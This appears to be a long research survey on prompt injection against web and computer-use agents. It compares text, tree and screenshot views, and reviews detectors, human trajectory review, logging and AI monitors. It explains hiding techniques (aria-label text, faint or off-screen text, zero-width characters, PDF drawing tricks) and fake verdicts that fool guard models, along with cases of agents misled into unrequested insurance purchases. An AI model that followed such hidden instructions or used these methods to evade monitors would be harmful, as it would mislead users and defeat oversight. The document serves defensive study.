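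VentureBeat reports that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. In a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. The two settings differ in much more than the view, including the agent's tasks and tools and the places where an attacker can put text, although VentureBeat presents this as the same attack moved to a different system.

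Later models did much better. Anthropic says in the card for Claude Opus 5 that, in its agent safety tests, the model improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting injections, across all three surfaces. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attacks on browser agents succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, that result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injections than GPT-5.6 Sol.

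These improvements make it harder to measure the effect of the view. If an attack always fails in every view, the views will look equally safe, even if a better attack would expose a difference.

### What a decisive experiment would hold constant

A decisive experiment would keep the model, agent software, tools, user requests and defences the same, and put the same injections in the same places on the pages. It would vary only the observation format: plain text, Markdown, HTML, a tree, a screenshot, or a tree with a screenshot.

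Before each run, a program would search the text observation for the injection, and a person or an OCR program would check the image. These checks could separate attacks that never reached the model from attacks that it resisted. If the experiment dropped injections that fail to appear in some views, as *BrowseSafe++* did, it could not measure how often each view keeps an attack from reaching the model.

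Testing the markup explanation would require artificial views. One view could add neutral labels to the plain text without showing what was hidden. Another could keep the HTML but delete the styles and comment marks that reveal hiding. A third could pad the plain text with harmless sentences until it was as long as the HTML. If the neutral labels alone reduced compliance, signs of hiding would not be the main reason that structure helps.

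The sample would also have to be larger than TRAP's. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% with 80% probability takes about 430 separate runs per view. Running each case several times would also help, since Gemini 2.5 Flash followed one TRAP injection in one run and rejected it in another with the same setup.

The attacker should have the same number of attempts to adapt to each view. Otherwise, an injection written for plain text would make screenshots look safer than they are. The researchers would also have to report how many ordinary tasks the agent completed in each view. An agent that completes only 12.5% of its tasks, as in the TRAP comparison, may avoid some injections because it never opens the calendar event that contains them.

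## Comparing views to find hidden instructions

The conversions described so far remove some hidden instructions as a side effect. A developer can also look for them directly by comparing two views of the same page to find text that appears in only one. A sentence that reaches the model but not the user's screen is suspicious however it is worded, so the check doesn't depend on recognising an injection. Simple comparison code also doesn't follow instructions in the text it processes, so an injection can't redirect it.

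### The basic comparison

As before, *T* is what the model receives and *H* is what the display shows. The comparison works as follows:

1. Collect *T*, using the same converter as the agent.
2. Render the page and take a screenshot of *H*.
3. Run OCR on the screenshot to estimate what a person could read.
4. List the words that are in *T* but not in the OCR text.
5. Remove those words, warn the user or stop the agent.

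In symbols, the fourth step is

*D* = words(*T*) \ words(OCR(*H*)),

where the backslash means "in the first set but not in the second". Swapping the two sets would find warnings that the model doesn't receive, such as the "no returns" sticker on the lamp.

Here is the result on the test page, with a screenshot of only the visible part of the window. "Absent" means that the sentence isn't in *T*, so there is nothing to flag:

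| Marker | Agent reads plain text | Agent reads the tree |
|---|---|---|
| HTML-comment | absent | absent |
| display:none | flagged | absent |
| background-colour | flagged | flagged |
| aria-label | absent | flagged |
| alt-text | absent | flagged |
| image-text | absent | absent |
| below-the-fold | flagged | flagged |
| user-comment | missed | missed |

The comparison finds every marker that the model receives and the user can't see. It misses the instruction in the ordinary comment because that text appears in both views.

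Comparing views also flags a lot of harmless text. Sites use `display:none` for collapsed menus and FAQ answers, icon buttons need an `aria-label` for screen readers, and plenty of useful text is below the fold. A full-page screenshot would capture the text below the fold. For menus, the software could hold the text back until the agent opens the menu. Screen-reader labels are harder because they never appear on the screen.

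### PhantomLint

PhantomLint (Murray, 2025), a tool that checks PDFs and web pages, reduces these false alarms by looking for suspicious wording first. It splits a document into blocks of text and uses a small language model to compare each block with ten phrases typical of injections, such as requests to ignore previous instructions or recommend a job candidate. It runs OCR only on blocks that resemble one of the phrases, and reports an injection if the suspicious words are missing from the OCR text.

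PhantomLint also crops the image to the smallest area that contains the block. Otherwise, a hidden instruction could escape detection if the same words were visible elsewhere on the page. This would be a particular problem in an article about prompt injection, which might quote several attacks openly and hide another.

Murray ran PhantomLint on 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. It flagged three, all wrongly, for a false-positive rate of about 0.09%. In two, the OCR program had misread letters from non-English alphabets, and the third had a block of very small type. Murray chose these papers because the organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted submissions, but the tool found none. The submitters may have removed the prompts before publication, or PhantomLint may have missed them.

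The tool also found the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents that Murray collected, mostly CVs and research papers, and correctly didn't flag six documents with visible prompts. But he found many of the documents by searching Google for phrases that are also on PhantomLint's list, so the test is weak evidence that the tool can find prompts with unusual wording. He didn't test the tool against an attacker who knew how it worked and could avoid those phrases.

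The main advantage of comparing views is that it can find hidden text whatever the text says, and PhantomLint gives this up by checking the wording first. None of the eight marker sentences resembles an instruction, so PhantomLint would miss them all. It would probably also miss a hidden false statement about a returns policy. On web pages it checks only text nodes, so it misses the `aria-label` values that an agent reading the tree receives.

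### Checking styles instead of pixels

OCR is slow. *The Cognitive Firewall* (Lan and Kaul, 2026) estimates what the user can see more quickly, using the element styles the browser has already computed. The first layer of the system blocks any page containing text with an opacity below 0.1, a font size near zero or a position outside the window. To limit false alarms, it exempts `aria-label` values and text that is merely below the fold. The check takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on average.

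By those three conditions, the check would flag none of the eight markers. It doesn't measure colour contrast, so it misses the sentence written in the background colour. It would block a heading that a developer had moved off-screen for screen readers, but not an instruction in an `aria-label`.

The published procedure also checks only the element directly around each piece of text. If a transparent box contains a paragraph, the browser paints the paragraph transparent but still reports the paragraph's own opacity as 1, so the procedure would let that text through.

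Lan and Kaul tested about 680 attacks, of which about 240 used visual hiding. The style check stopped 89, which is 13.1% of all the attacks and about 37% of the visually hidden ones it was designed to catch. A cloud model that looked for manipulative text and a set of rules that limited the agent's actions stopped nearly all the rest, and 0.88% of all attacks succeeded. The complete system also blocked 1.7% of harmless tasks, which Lan and Kaul attribute to the rules on actions.

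The evaluation also included 300 attacks by someone who knew the system's design. The style check stopped none of them, and the other layers stopped all but two. In one group, the attacker split an instruction into single characters to get past the first layer. The other two groups relied on polite wording and on websites that the rules allowed, so the style check may have had nothing to find. The result doesn't show how well the check would work against an attacker who chose a better way to hide text.

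### Removing hidden text before retrieval

A *sanitizer* removes risky parts of a page before a model reads it. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) tested sanitizing for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of pages and gives the model the passages that best match a question. Their collection had 6,200 pages styled as social media posts, with harmless copies for comparison.

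The tests covered two kinds of cleaning. The sanitizer removed hidden elements and risky attributes from the markup. *Unicode normalisation* removed invisible "zero-width" characters and replaced some characters that look like others. An attacker can use both kinds of characters to make the text that software reads differ from the text a person sees.

These are the attack success rates:

| Place or technique | No defence | Sanitizer | Normalisation | All defences |
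|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Alternative text | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| ARIA attributes | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |

The last column adds a rule that every sentence of the answer must cite a passage. The sanitizer helped with three of the five techniques, and normalisation helped with a fourth. Neither helped much with ARIA attributes, which include `aria-label`, so the drop in that row probably comes mostly from the citation rule.

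Cleaning added little delay to a typical one-second query, about 31 milliseconds for the sanitizer and 5 for normalisation. But it did nothing about visible commands in the body of a page, which accounted for 49% of the attacks that still succeeded with the defences on.

Guo and Wei also tried adapted attacks on 2,350 pages from real blogs, forums and documentation sites. The attack success rate rose from 12.0% to 15.8% with the sanitizer and from 22.7% to 28.9% without a defence. These increases are proportionally similar, so the new wording may simply have persuaded the models more often. They left testing against attackers who know the system's full prompt to future work.

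### Evidence inside a PDF

Agents receive PDFs as downloads and email attachments. Converting a PDF to plain text discards the drawing commands that show whether the text was visible. For example, a PDF can contain letters drawn with neither a fill nor an outline, which are invisible on the page but easy to extract.

In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) built a detector that reads those commands along with the text. It counts features such as white text, tiny fonts and text outside the page, and combines these counts with the words, without running OCR. They generated 29,322 one-page PDFs for training and testing. Each injected file had a *matched confounder*, a harmless variant of the same document, so that the detector couldn't succeed just by recognising files that the generator had changed.

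On 2,919 test files, the detector caught 971 of 973 injections and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files, or 4%. The published accuracy on the matched files implies that nearly all the false alarms were confounders, which are harmless files with unusual features. The detector flagged about 8% of these and seems to have flagged very few untouched documents.

Neither the extracted text nor the drawing commands were enough alone. PromptGuard, a text classifier from Meta, caught 25% of the injections from the text alone. The better of two models that used only the drawing commands had an F1 score of 0.651, compared with 0.960 for the combined detector. Another text-only model scored perfectly, but Thienpreecha and Subramanian found that it had learned to recognise markers the generator had left in the files.

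A 4% false-positive rate is a serious problem if attacks are rare. If one file in 1,000 contains an injection, that rate produces about 40 false alarms for each real injection. PhantomLint's rate on research papers would produce about one false alarm.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian didn't test attackers who knew about the detector, but they did withhold some kinds of attack from training. When the message was in an acrostic, the detector scored the injected file higher than its harmless partner in only 42.4% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance.

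### When no text is missing

Two views can also contain the same words but have different meanings. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) describes 25 ways to make a PDF's extracted text differ from its visible page. Some change only the word order. For example, a PDF can show two columns that a person reads across, while the file stores the entire left column before the right. If the columns pair names with amounts, the extracted text may no longer show which amount belongs to whom.

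PhantomLint's comparison and filters for hidden text would both find nothing here, because every extracted word is visible on the page. A comparison that checked word order would detect the difference, but it would also flag many ordinary documents in which the extractor takes columns in a different order from the one a person would read.

*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) reports similar problems in Office files. In one example, a spreadsheet cell contains 1,000,000, but its number format tells Excel to display thousands, so the user sees $1,000. A common converter gives the model the full number. The model could then report a budget a thousand times larger than the one the user approved, without any instruction from the attacker. This attack misled all four chat assistants tested and three of four coding agents, each in at least nine of ten trials.

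Li's defence, Prism, replaces the extracted text instead of flagging it. It uses the rules of the Office format to work out what the application would display, which takes about half a millisecond per document, and gives the model only that text. If the rules aren't enough to determine what would be displayed, Prism renders the document in several programs and compares the results. Li reports that Prism also works on new attack content, though that is an easier test than facing an attacker who looks for gaps in its rules.

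### Faint text in screenshots

For an agent that receives only screenshots, there is no extracted text to compare with the image. The mismatch is between what the model can read in the pixels and what a person notices. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, make a second image in which faint text should be easier to read. For each pixel with grey value *Y* on a scale from 0 to 255, the program does this:

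- If *Y* is above 240, it inverts the colour, so white becomes black.
- Otherwise, it leaves the colour alone.

SnapGuard runs OCR on both images, combines the text and searches it for requests to click something, enter a password or ignore the user. A separate test flags images with unusually little variation in local detail.

How well the inversion works depends on whether the text's grey value is above or below 240. On a white background, text with a grey value of 235 stays at 235 while the background turns black, so the text becomes easy to read. Text at 243 turns to 12 on a background of 0, so the difference is still only 12 levels, the same as in the faint text that Li, Geng and colleagues used on phones. Pure yellow has a grey value of about 226, so the program wouldn't invert a yellow background like the one in Brave's attack on Comet.

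PhantomLint does the opposite with faint text, blurring low-contrast areas before running OCR, because its OCR program can read letters one colour level away from white, which no ordinary reader would notice. Each method suits its purpose, since PhantomLint uses OCR to estimate what a person can see, while SnapGuard uses it to find what a model might read. A comparison for screenshots would need both an enhanced and a blurred image, and would flag text that appears only in the enhanced one. SnapGuard merges its two lists of text, so it doesn't record whether a sentence was faint.

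SnapGuard detected an average of 66% of attacks across eight kinds. Du and colleagues found that the rate fell to 57% without the inversion. Detection rates ranged from 13% for one set of altered product images to 82% for one set of malicious instructions in pop-ups, messages and emails. The false-positive rate was 4% for images with embedded text and 14% for screenshots. If errors were independent, 20 harmless screenshots would have a 95% chance of causing at least one false alarm.

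The attacks came from existing benchmarks, and none was adapted to SnapGuard. Du and colleagues tested SnapGuard on images with random noise but left adaptive attackers to future work.

Any rule about faint text needs a cutoff like SnapGuard's 240. Lan and Kaul's limit allows black text at 11% opacity on a white page. That text has a contrast ratio of about 1.3 to 1, far below the 4.5 to 1 that Khodayari and colleagues used. People's eyesight and screens differ, so no cutoff matches what every user can see. An attacker who knows the cutoff can choose a colour that just passes it.

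### Giving a model both views

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARD*, trained a guard model that takes a page's HTML text, its screenshot and the user's request as input. It classifies whether an injection is in the HTML, the screenshot, both or neither. The model comes in two small versions, with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters.

WARD's results on fixed attacks are much better than SnapGuard's. It caught at least 99.6% of the attacks in its own test set and all the attacks in four other benchmarks. On ordinary WebArena tasks, it wrongly flagged 0.20% to 0.35% of steps. If errors were independent, an agent taking 20 steps would have roughly a 4% to 7% chance of at least one false alarm.

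WARD gives its model both views but has no step that lists the HTML text missing from the screenshot. Its training data also discourages treating every mismatch as an attack, because Cao and colleagues inserted both harmless and malicious text into the HTML alone, the screenshot alone or both. This probably helps keep the false-positive rate low, since hidden text is often harmless. But it also means that WARD has to judge the text by its purpose, which an attacker can try to disguise.

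Giving an agent two views doesn't necessarily protect it either, as the results for the phone agent M3A showed. Ordinary code could instead compare the views and label each sentence "visible" or "not visible" before a guard model judged it. The guard model would then have reliable evidence about visibility, and it could still accept text that isn't visible but is legitimate, such as a normal screen-reader label.

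The guard also needs to receive the same text as the agent. Cao and colleagues describe a converter that keeps a page's text and tag names. If the converter drops attributes, WARD won't receive an instruction in an `aria-label`, but an agent reading the accessibility tree will.

### Attacks on the guard

An attacker who knows that a guard model reads the page can write instructions for the guard as well as the agent. Cao and colleagues tested this by adding a fake verdict, written in the format of WARD's answers, that declared a malicious page harmless. The larger version of WARD caught every attack in one benchmark without the fake verdict, but only 26% when the verdict was in both the HTML and the screenshot. After training on similar tricks with different wording, it caught every attack even with the verdict present.

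WARD also had the most thorough adaptive testing of these defences. An attacking model received the guard's reasoning after each failure and could rewrite the injection up to ten times. It succeeded in 5.6% of cases against the smaller version of WARD and 3.1% against the larger one, down from 28.8% and 21.9% before WARD was trained on such attacks. However, the test used the same attacking model and method that had produced the training examples, and it allowed fewer attempts than BrowseSafe-Adapt, which gave its attacker up to 64.

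Cao and colleagues also tested attacks on tasks such as summarising documents, using a different attacking model and method. About 3% of these attacks succeeded. The attacks involved only text, so the result doesn't show whether the screenshot helped.

One successful attack on WARD created no mismatch between the page's text and its image. The user had asked for the first ten used bikes under €200 in Berlin from a marketplace site. The attacker added a visible "Smart Search" box that looked like a normal feature and contained ten invented listings in the format the user had requested. Cao and colleagues note that a guard strict enough to reject the box would probably reject many genuine ones. They also say that WARD may not detect pixel-level attacks such as WebInject, which have no readable instruction in either view.

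### Checking the page that the agent uses

A comparison protects the agent only if it checks the same page that the agent receives. PhantomLint can render a web page itself, but if the agent then downloads the page again, an advertisement may have changed or a script may have added text since the check. A server could also send the checker a clean page and the agent a different one. Text sent only to AI systems can be hard to find automatically. Four sites in the cloaking study sent such text, and Chen and colleagues found three of them only by reading the pages manually.

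The safest arrangement is to capture the text and the screenshot from the same page load, compare them, and give the model those exact copies. The page can still change before the agent clicks, so the software would have to repeat the comparison at every step.

The checker also has to know which view the model will receive. Liu and Ming found one web chat service that seemed to give the model page images for short PDFs and extracted text for longer ones. A developer who tested only short files would have concluded that hidden text couldn't reach the model.

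Repeated checks take time. PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds to check a conference paper on a laptop, though it could be faster on a short web page. SnapGuard took 1.8 seconds per screenshot, almost all of it for OCR, so it would add a minute and a half to a 50-step task. WARD took about 2.4 seconds per step on a data-centre graphics processor, but it can run while the agent chooses its next action, which took longer than WARD's check in every test. The style check and Prism's rules are fast enough to run at every step, but they can only catch the kinds of hiding their developers anticipated.

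Attackers can also exploit the extra views to cause false alarms. An attacker who can't hide an instruction from OCR can still add harmless visible text that the OCR program misreads, such as unusual lettering. The comparison would then wrongly report that text as hidden. If the software stops the agent whenever the comparison reports hidden text, the attacker can block the task without getting an instruction to the model. ScaleGuard, which compares an image at several sizes, could also raise false alarms on harmless images that produce different readings at different sizes.

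## What human reviewers can see

When an automatic check misses a hidden instruction, a user watching the agent or a reviewer reading its *trajectory* later may still notice the agent doing something odd. The trajectory is the recorded sequence of the agent's observations, reasoning and actions. Both the user and the reviewer need to find out why the agent acted as it did, but the cause may not be in anything they can see.

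### What a reviewer gets

A person watching an agent live usually sees the browser window beside a running description of the agent's work. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for supervising agents, displays the agent's plan, each action, summaries of groups of actions, and a live view of the browser. It also saves screenshots at regular intervals and summarizes the answer at the end.

Reviewers who examine a run after it ends often get less information. The people who judged safety for *RealGUINoise* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on cluttered interfaces, received the task, a list of unsafe outcomes, and the agent's screenshots and actions. Reviewers for *Just Do It!?* (2025), a study of agents that pursue a task when they shouldn't, also got the agent's reasoning at each step. Neither group received page text.

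Such records can be enough to diagnose ordinary failures. In *CUADebug*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had pairs of annotators use screenshots, actions and reasoning to trace 204 failed desktop runs to the step that introduced the error. Before any discussion, the two annotators chose the same step 85.8% of the time. They were checking a diagnosis that a program had proposed, which may have raised the agreement rate. Two careful annotators can also agree on the wrong step if the record leaves out the real cause.

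### A click with no visible cause

Suppose a user asks an agent to put the desk lamp in the basket. An advertiser's script has given the "Buy" button a long `aria-label` containing the false claim that buying the lamp requires an insurance plan. The agent takes a screenshot, then requests the accessibility tree to find the button's reference number. The model receives the label as part of the tree, and the agent buys the insurance before adding the lamp to the basket.

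A log of screenshots and clicks would look like this:

```
Step 3   [screenshot: lamp page]        click "Insurance" in the menu
Step 4   [screenshot: insurance page]   click "Add two-year plan"
Step 5   [screenshot: lamp page]        click "Buy"
```

The reviewer sees an ordinary lamp page and then an unprompted detour to buy insurance. Enlarging the screenshot won't help, because it never contained the label. If the log includes the agent's reasoning, it may include a claim that the shop requires insurance, which looks like something the model made up. A reviewer using the error categories in *CUADebug* would probably file the case under faulty task reasoning, the largest category, with 110 of the 204 failures.

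The reviewer could reopen the page and inspect the button with the browser's developer tools. But the advertisement may have changed since the run, or the server may send the reviewer a different page, so finding nothing there proves little.

If the log also listed the agent's request for the tree, the reviewer would at least know that some text had reached the model between the screenshot and the click.

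### The same cause in a complete log

If the log contains every tree in full, the label is somewhere in it. But with 3,000 lines per tree and 20 steps in the run, the reviewer has 60,000 lines to read, which would take nearly 17 hours at one line per second.

Real logs are also too long to read comfortably. The failed search-agent runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 73.1 messages and 65,100 tokens. The researchers considered reading each one in full too slow, so they had a language model suggest passages for people to check.

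Searching for "insurance" would be quicker, and it would find the label here because the label and the odd action share that word. It's harder to search for the cause of an omission. If the agent failed to mention that the lamp was non-returnable, there would be no strange click to suggest a search term.

The review tool can also leave out the evidence. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a system that condenses the trees from recorded runs before a language model checks them. It cuts each element's name to 110 characters and returns at most 150 lines at a time. A search across steps returns only the first match in each step, for up to 12 steps. A person searching the lamp page with this tool might find only the shop's own "Insurance" link, because the menu comes before the button. If the false condition began after the 110th character of the button's name, the condensed tree would omit it, even though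 the agent had received the full name.

### How well people find errors in a trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. Excluding runs that hit time limits or technical faults, the person and agent together got the result wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to compare aquarium prices. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart contained only two.

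The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. A *flowchart* showed the agent's steps, a *citation* summary linked a written explanation to screenshots, and a *specification* listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citation summary and 65% with the specification. Each design had different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

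The researchers noticed that Magentic-UI sometimes cited text it had never scrolled to, so no screenshot showed it. They took the missing screenshots by hand and added them to the summaries. This was sensible for a study of summaries, but it removed a problem that ordinary reviewers would face, which is that the screenshots don't show the text that influenced the agent.

In the third study, participants used both the standard trace and a new interface built around the specification. They judged 35 of 48 answers correctly (73%) with the standard trace and 37 (77%) with the new interface. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the whole improvement came from accepting two more right answers. With the new interface, correctly rejecting a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds, down from 271. But when participants missed an error,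 their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

The new interface put a green tick next to a requirement whenever the agent's own account listed it as met, even if the account was wrong. The ticks may therefore have made people more confident in the agent's mistakes. These samples are small, but the result is a good reason for caution about studies that measure only how users feel. In *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, 14 researchers reported understanding an agent's decisions better with a new display of long research runs, but that doesn't establish that they would catch more errors.

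### Supervising an agent on manipulative pages

*Dark patterns* are designs that push users towards choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for a paid service. Tang, Chen and colleagues tested whether supervision helps against them in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025). Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, an early commercial web agent, on another eight. Each task involved one of 16 dark patterns. As supervisors, they watched a recording of Operator and could pause it or reject its actions.

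Tang and colleagues write that supervision improved avoidance in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their published rates show an improvement in 10, no change in 4 and a decline in 2.

Some of the improvement probably came from Operator. In an earlier part of the study, Operator avoided 11 of the patterns without supervision and paused to ask for confirmation on the other five. These are the avoidance rates for those five:

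| Dark pattern | Person alone | Person supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Trick questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Unnecessary registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |

A request for confirmation seems to have helped with the first four, but supervisors still missed the disguised information two-thirds of the time. They also reported noticing slightly fewer dark patterns than people working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent selected or the tab it opened.

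Thirteen participants said they had to guess why Operator made its choices. Operator doesn't give its reasons by default, so for their own analysis Tang and colleagues asked it to explain each step after the task. Such an explanation can be plausible but made up afterwards, so a reviewer needs to see the input the model received to check it.

### Fine print that nobody reads

In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) put malicious instructions in the text of privacy policies. They tested six agents and 39 people on 39 tasks, such as looking up a flight booking. Each person did six tasks, each with a different kind of attack, including the one in the privacy policy.

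Of the 39 people, 38 accepted the malicious policy, and 35 went on to enter sensitive information that the task didn't call for. The attack's success rate against the agents ranged from 18% for Operator to 74% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because an agent had to carry out the embedded instruction, while a person only had to accept the policy and enter the data.

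Chen and colleagues conclude that human oversight may not reliably prevent such failures. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because participants did the tasks themselves instead of supervising an agent. Participants also used invented personal data, so they had little to lose by clicking through without reading the policy. A reviewer trying to explain a data leak has much more reason to read it.

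The study also tested pre-selected subscriptions, but it gives two different rates for how often they tricked people, 35.9% in the text and 76.9% in the results table. This makes it poor evidence about whether people handle such defaults better than agents. *SusBench* (2025) tested several kinds of dark pattern and found that 29 people avoided 67.5% of them, while the best agent avoided 68.3%.

### Hidden content and overlooked content

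All these experiments tested errors or manipulation that people could in principle have found on the screen:

| Study | What participants did | What they had to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | supervised runs or checked finished ones | ordinary mistakes by the agent |
| Tang and colleagues | worked alone or supervised a recording | visible dark patterns |
| Chen and colleagues | did the tasks themselves | visible text that people tend to skim |

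Programming experiments show a similar problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people code from an agent, some of which had defects that the supplied tests didn't catch. Participants could open and read the defective code, but they fixed 28 of 71 such defects and were usually confident in the code when they missed one.

In the phone study by Li, Geng and colleagues, nobody noticed the faint text without prompting. That study comes closer to testing hidden content, but none of the experiments covered here tested whether reviewers given a run steered by an `aria-label` found the cause using screenshots, a full tree, or both.

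People miss much of what is visible, and with only screenshots they would have almost no chance of finding the hidden label on the lamp page. With the right log, though, a hidden label could be easier to find than a misleading policy, because software can flag a sentence that is missing from the screen, while the reviewer has to judge whether a visible one is misleading.

### An answer to a question that wasn't on the page

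The agent's output can sometimes reveal a mismatch even if the reviewer has no log. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) made two PDF versions of an algebra quiz. Both showed the same five questions and an optional challenge. The second version's extractable text also included a sixth question, an ordinary quadratic equation that didn't appear on the printed page.

Howard gave each version to two assistants, Claude and Codex, and asked for a complete answer sheet. With the first version, both answered the five questions and the challenge. With the second, both also answered question six, and their answers to it were correct.

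A teacher with the printed quiz would immediately see an extra answer. Both assistants explained it on their answer sheets, noting that the question was in the PDF's text but not on the visible page. Both left out other hidden requests, including one to identify the model. They seem to have treated the extra question as part of the assignment and the other requests as something to ignore.

Each assistant ran only once on each version, so the test can't show how often this happens. It does suggest an easy check: matching each part of the output to something in the visible document. On the lamp page, the insurance plan in the basket would fail that check because the user never asked for it.

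The check works only when hidden text adds something. If the hidden text had instead changed a number in question three, the answer sheet would still have had the usual five answers, and the wrong one would have looked like a simple mistake.

### What a log has to keep

For *What Did It Actually Do?*, Peng and Li (2026) interviewed 16 people about agents that can change files and settings on a computer. Participants wanted to check afterwards what an agent had done, and one said of its changes, "I also want to know what led to each one." Peng and Li propose a display that shows a timeline, the files and services the agent used, its permissions, the source of each action, and any lasting changes.

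A timeline is much easier to produce than a cause. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), which sets out how to investigate the agent OpenClaw after an incident, treats the record of what the agent did as a separate stage from explaining why. To explain the insurance purchase, a reviewer would need answers to four questions:

| Question | What the log has to contain |
|---|---|
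| Did the text reach the model? | the exact input at that step, after all conversion and pruning |
| Could the user have seen it? | the page as rendered at that moment, at full resolution |
| Did preprocessing remove a warning or other useful text? | the removed content, or the complete page before removal |
| Why did preprocessing keep or remove it? | the software version and settings |

The model's exact input includes any zoomed images and any text that the agent's scripts returned. If the software shrank a screenshot, the log needs both the smaller copy, which the model received, and the original, which is closer to what the user saw.

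Reviewers need the saved input even when they know the converter's version number. Rerunning an old converter on a saved page may reproduce the output if the converter follows fixed rules, but a language model that selects lines can choose different ones the second time. The version number still helps reviewers find other runs affected by the same fault.

Some systems already record part of what reviewers need. *T2T Technical Report* (2026), on turning video tutorials into training data for agents, describes a record of each resized frame's dimensions and how the software chose the frame. This record is meant to let people audit the data without repeating the process. The benchmark in *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (2026) saves the rendered page, the accessibility tree and a simplified reading view for every state. A reviewer would also need to know which of those views the model received.

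*K-Dense BYOK* (2026) cites a survey that found no agreed format for such records. The paper describes an AI research assistant with a tamper-evident log, whose recorder is outside the agent's control. If only the model has asserted a link between two items, the recorder marks the link "declared" and never treats it as observed. In the lamp case, the model's statement that the shop required insurance would be a declared cause, while the label's presence in the model's input would be an observed fact.

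Even then, finding the label in the input doesn't prove that it caused the purchase. The reviewer could test this by running the step several times each with and without the label. If the agent goes to the insurance page in nine of ten runs with the label and none without it, the label is very likely the cause. This test requires the exact input, including the user's request and earlier messages, and access to the same version of the model.

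The reviewer also needs help finding the label. Comparing the input with the screenshot at the suspicious step would produce a short list of labels that includes it. False alarms matter less here than in an automatic check, because a person investigating one click can easily look through ten harmless labels to find the harmful one.

### Storage and privacy

A complete log needn't be enormous. Suppose a run has 50 steps, each with a 1 MB screenshot, 500 KB of HTML and a 30,000-token tree. At about four characters per token, each tree takes up 120 KB. The whole run needs 50 MB for images, 25 MB for HTML and 6 MB for trees, or 81 MB. A company with 10,000 such runs a day would store about 810 GB daily before compression.

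The trees are the smallest part of that total. If an agent works from page text, a developer who saves only screenshots keeps the largest part of the record and leaves out the part most likely to explain a strange action. Consecutive trees also repeat most of their text, so saving only the changes would take even less space.

Privacy is harder to protect, because an agent that reads email or bank pages produces a log full of other people's messages and account details. Blurring a name in the screenshot doesn't remove it from a logged tree, which can also contain text the screenshot doesn't show, such as text below the fold.

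Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*, an examination of Anthropic's desktop agent, found that deleting a session removed its screenshots but not the logs of the helper agents it had started. In Pluto's tests, 3.5 MB of these logs remained, including complete histories of the helpers' tool calls. Any account on the computer could read them, so the user's data stayed exposed. A reviewer would no longer have had the screenshots to compare with the logs.

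Removing personal details automatically would reduce the risk, but it could destroy evidence. A filter that deletes every email address would delete the address an injection told the agent to send data to. Replacing each address with a consistent code would preserve the link between the injected text and the message the agent sent. A separate encrypted copy of the originals could be available only for investigations.

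Developers could also keep full logs for a short time and save them for longer only when the agent buys something, sends a message or changes a file. For a purchase, they would have to save the earlier steps too, because the agent may have read the false condition several pages before it paid.

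## What automatic monitors and judges can see

Software can read logs that are too long for a person to read. A *monitor* is a program, often a language model, that watches an agent's trajectory for harmful or off-task behaviour. A *judge* is a model that decides afterwards whether a run succeeded or went wrong. A developer has to choose which parts of the trajectory each one receives and in what form, so both depend on preprocessing too.

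### What to give a monitor

Take the run in which a false claim in a button's `aria-label` leads the agent to buy insurance for the desk lamp. A developer could give a monitor any of these inputs:

| Monitor's input | Does it contain the false claim? | Can the claim mislead the monitor? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own observations, including the tree | yes | yes |
| Separate screenshots | no | no, though visible text on the page can |
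| A written summary of each step | only if the summary mentions it | yes, if the summary repeats it as fact |
| The user's request and the agent's actions | no | no |

A monitor that receives the tree can trace the purchase to the label. But it reads the same text as the agent, so it may also treat insurance as a shop requirement. Page-level detectors have the same weakness, as the fake verdicts aimed at WARD showed.

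A monitor that receives only screenshots can't see the label. It can still detect that the user asked for a lamp and the agent is buying an insurance plan, which may be enough to stop the purchase. The reviewer would then know that something went wrong but not why.

Screenshots help less when hidden text changes the agent's choice instead of adding an action. If a label leads the agent to pick the more expensive of two lamps, every click looks like part of the task.

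### Screenshots and trees as evidence of success

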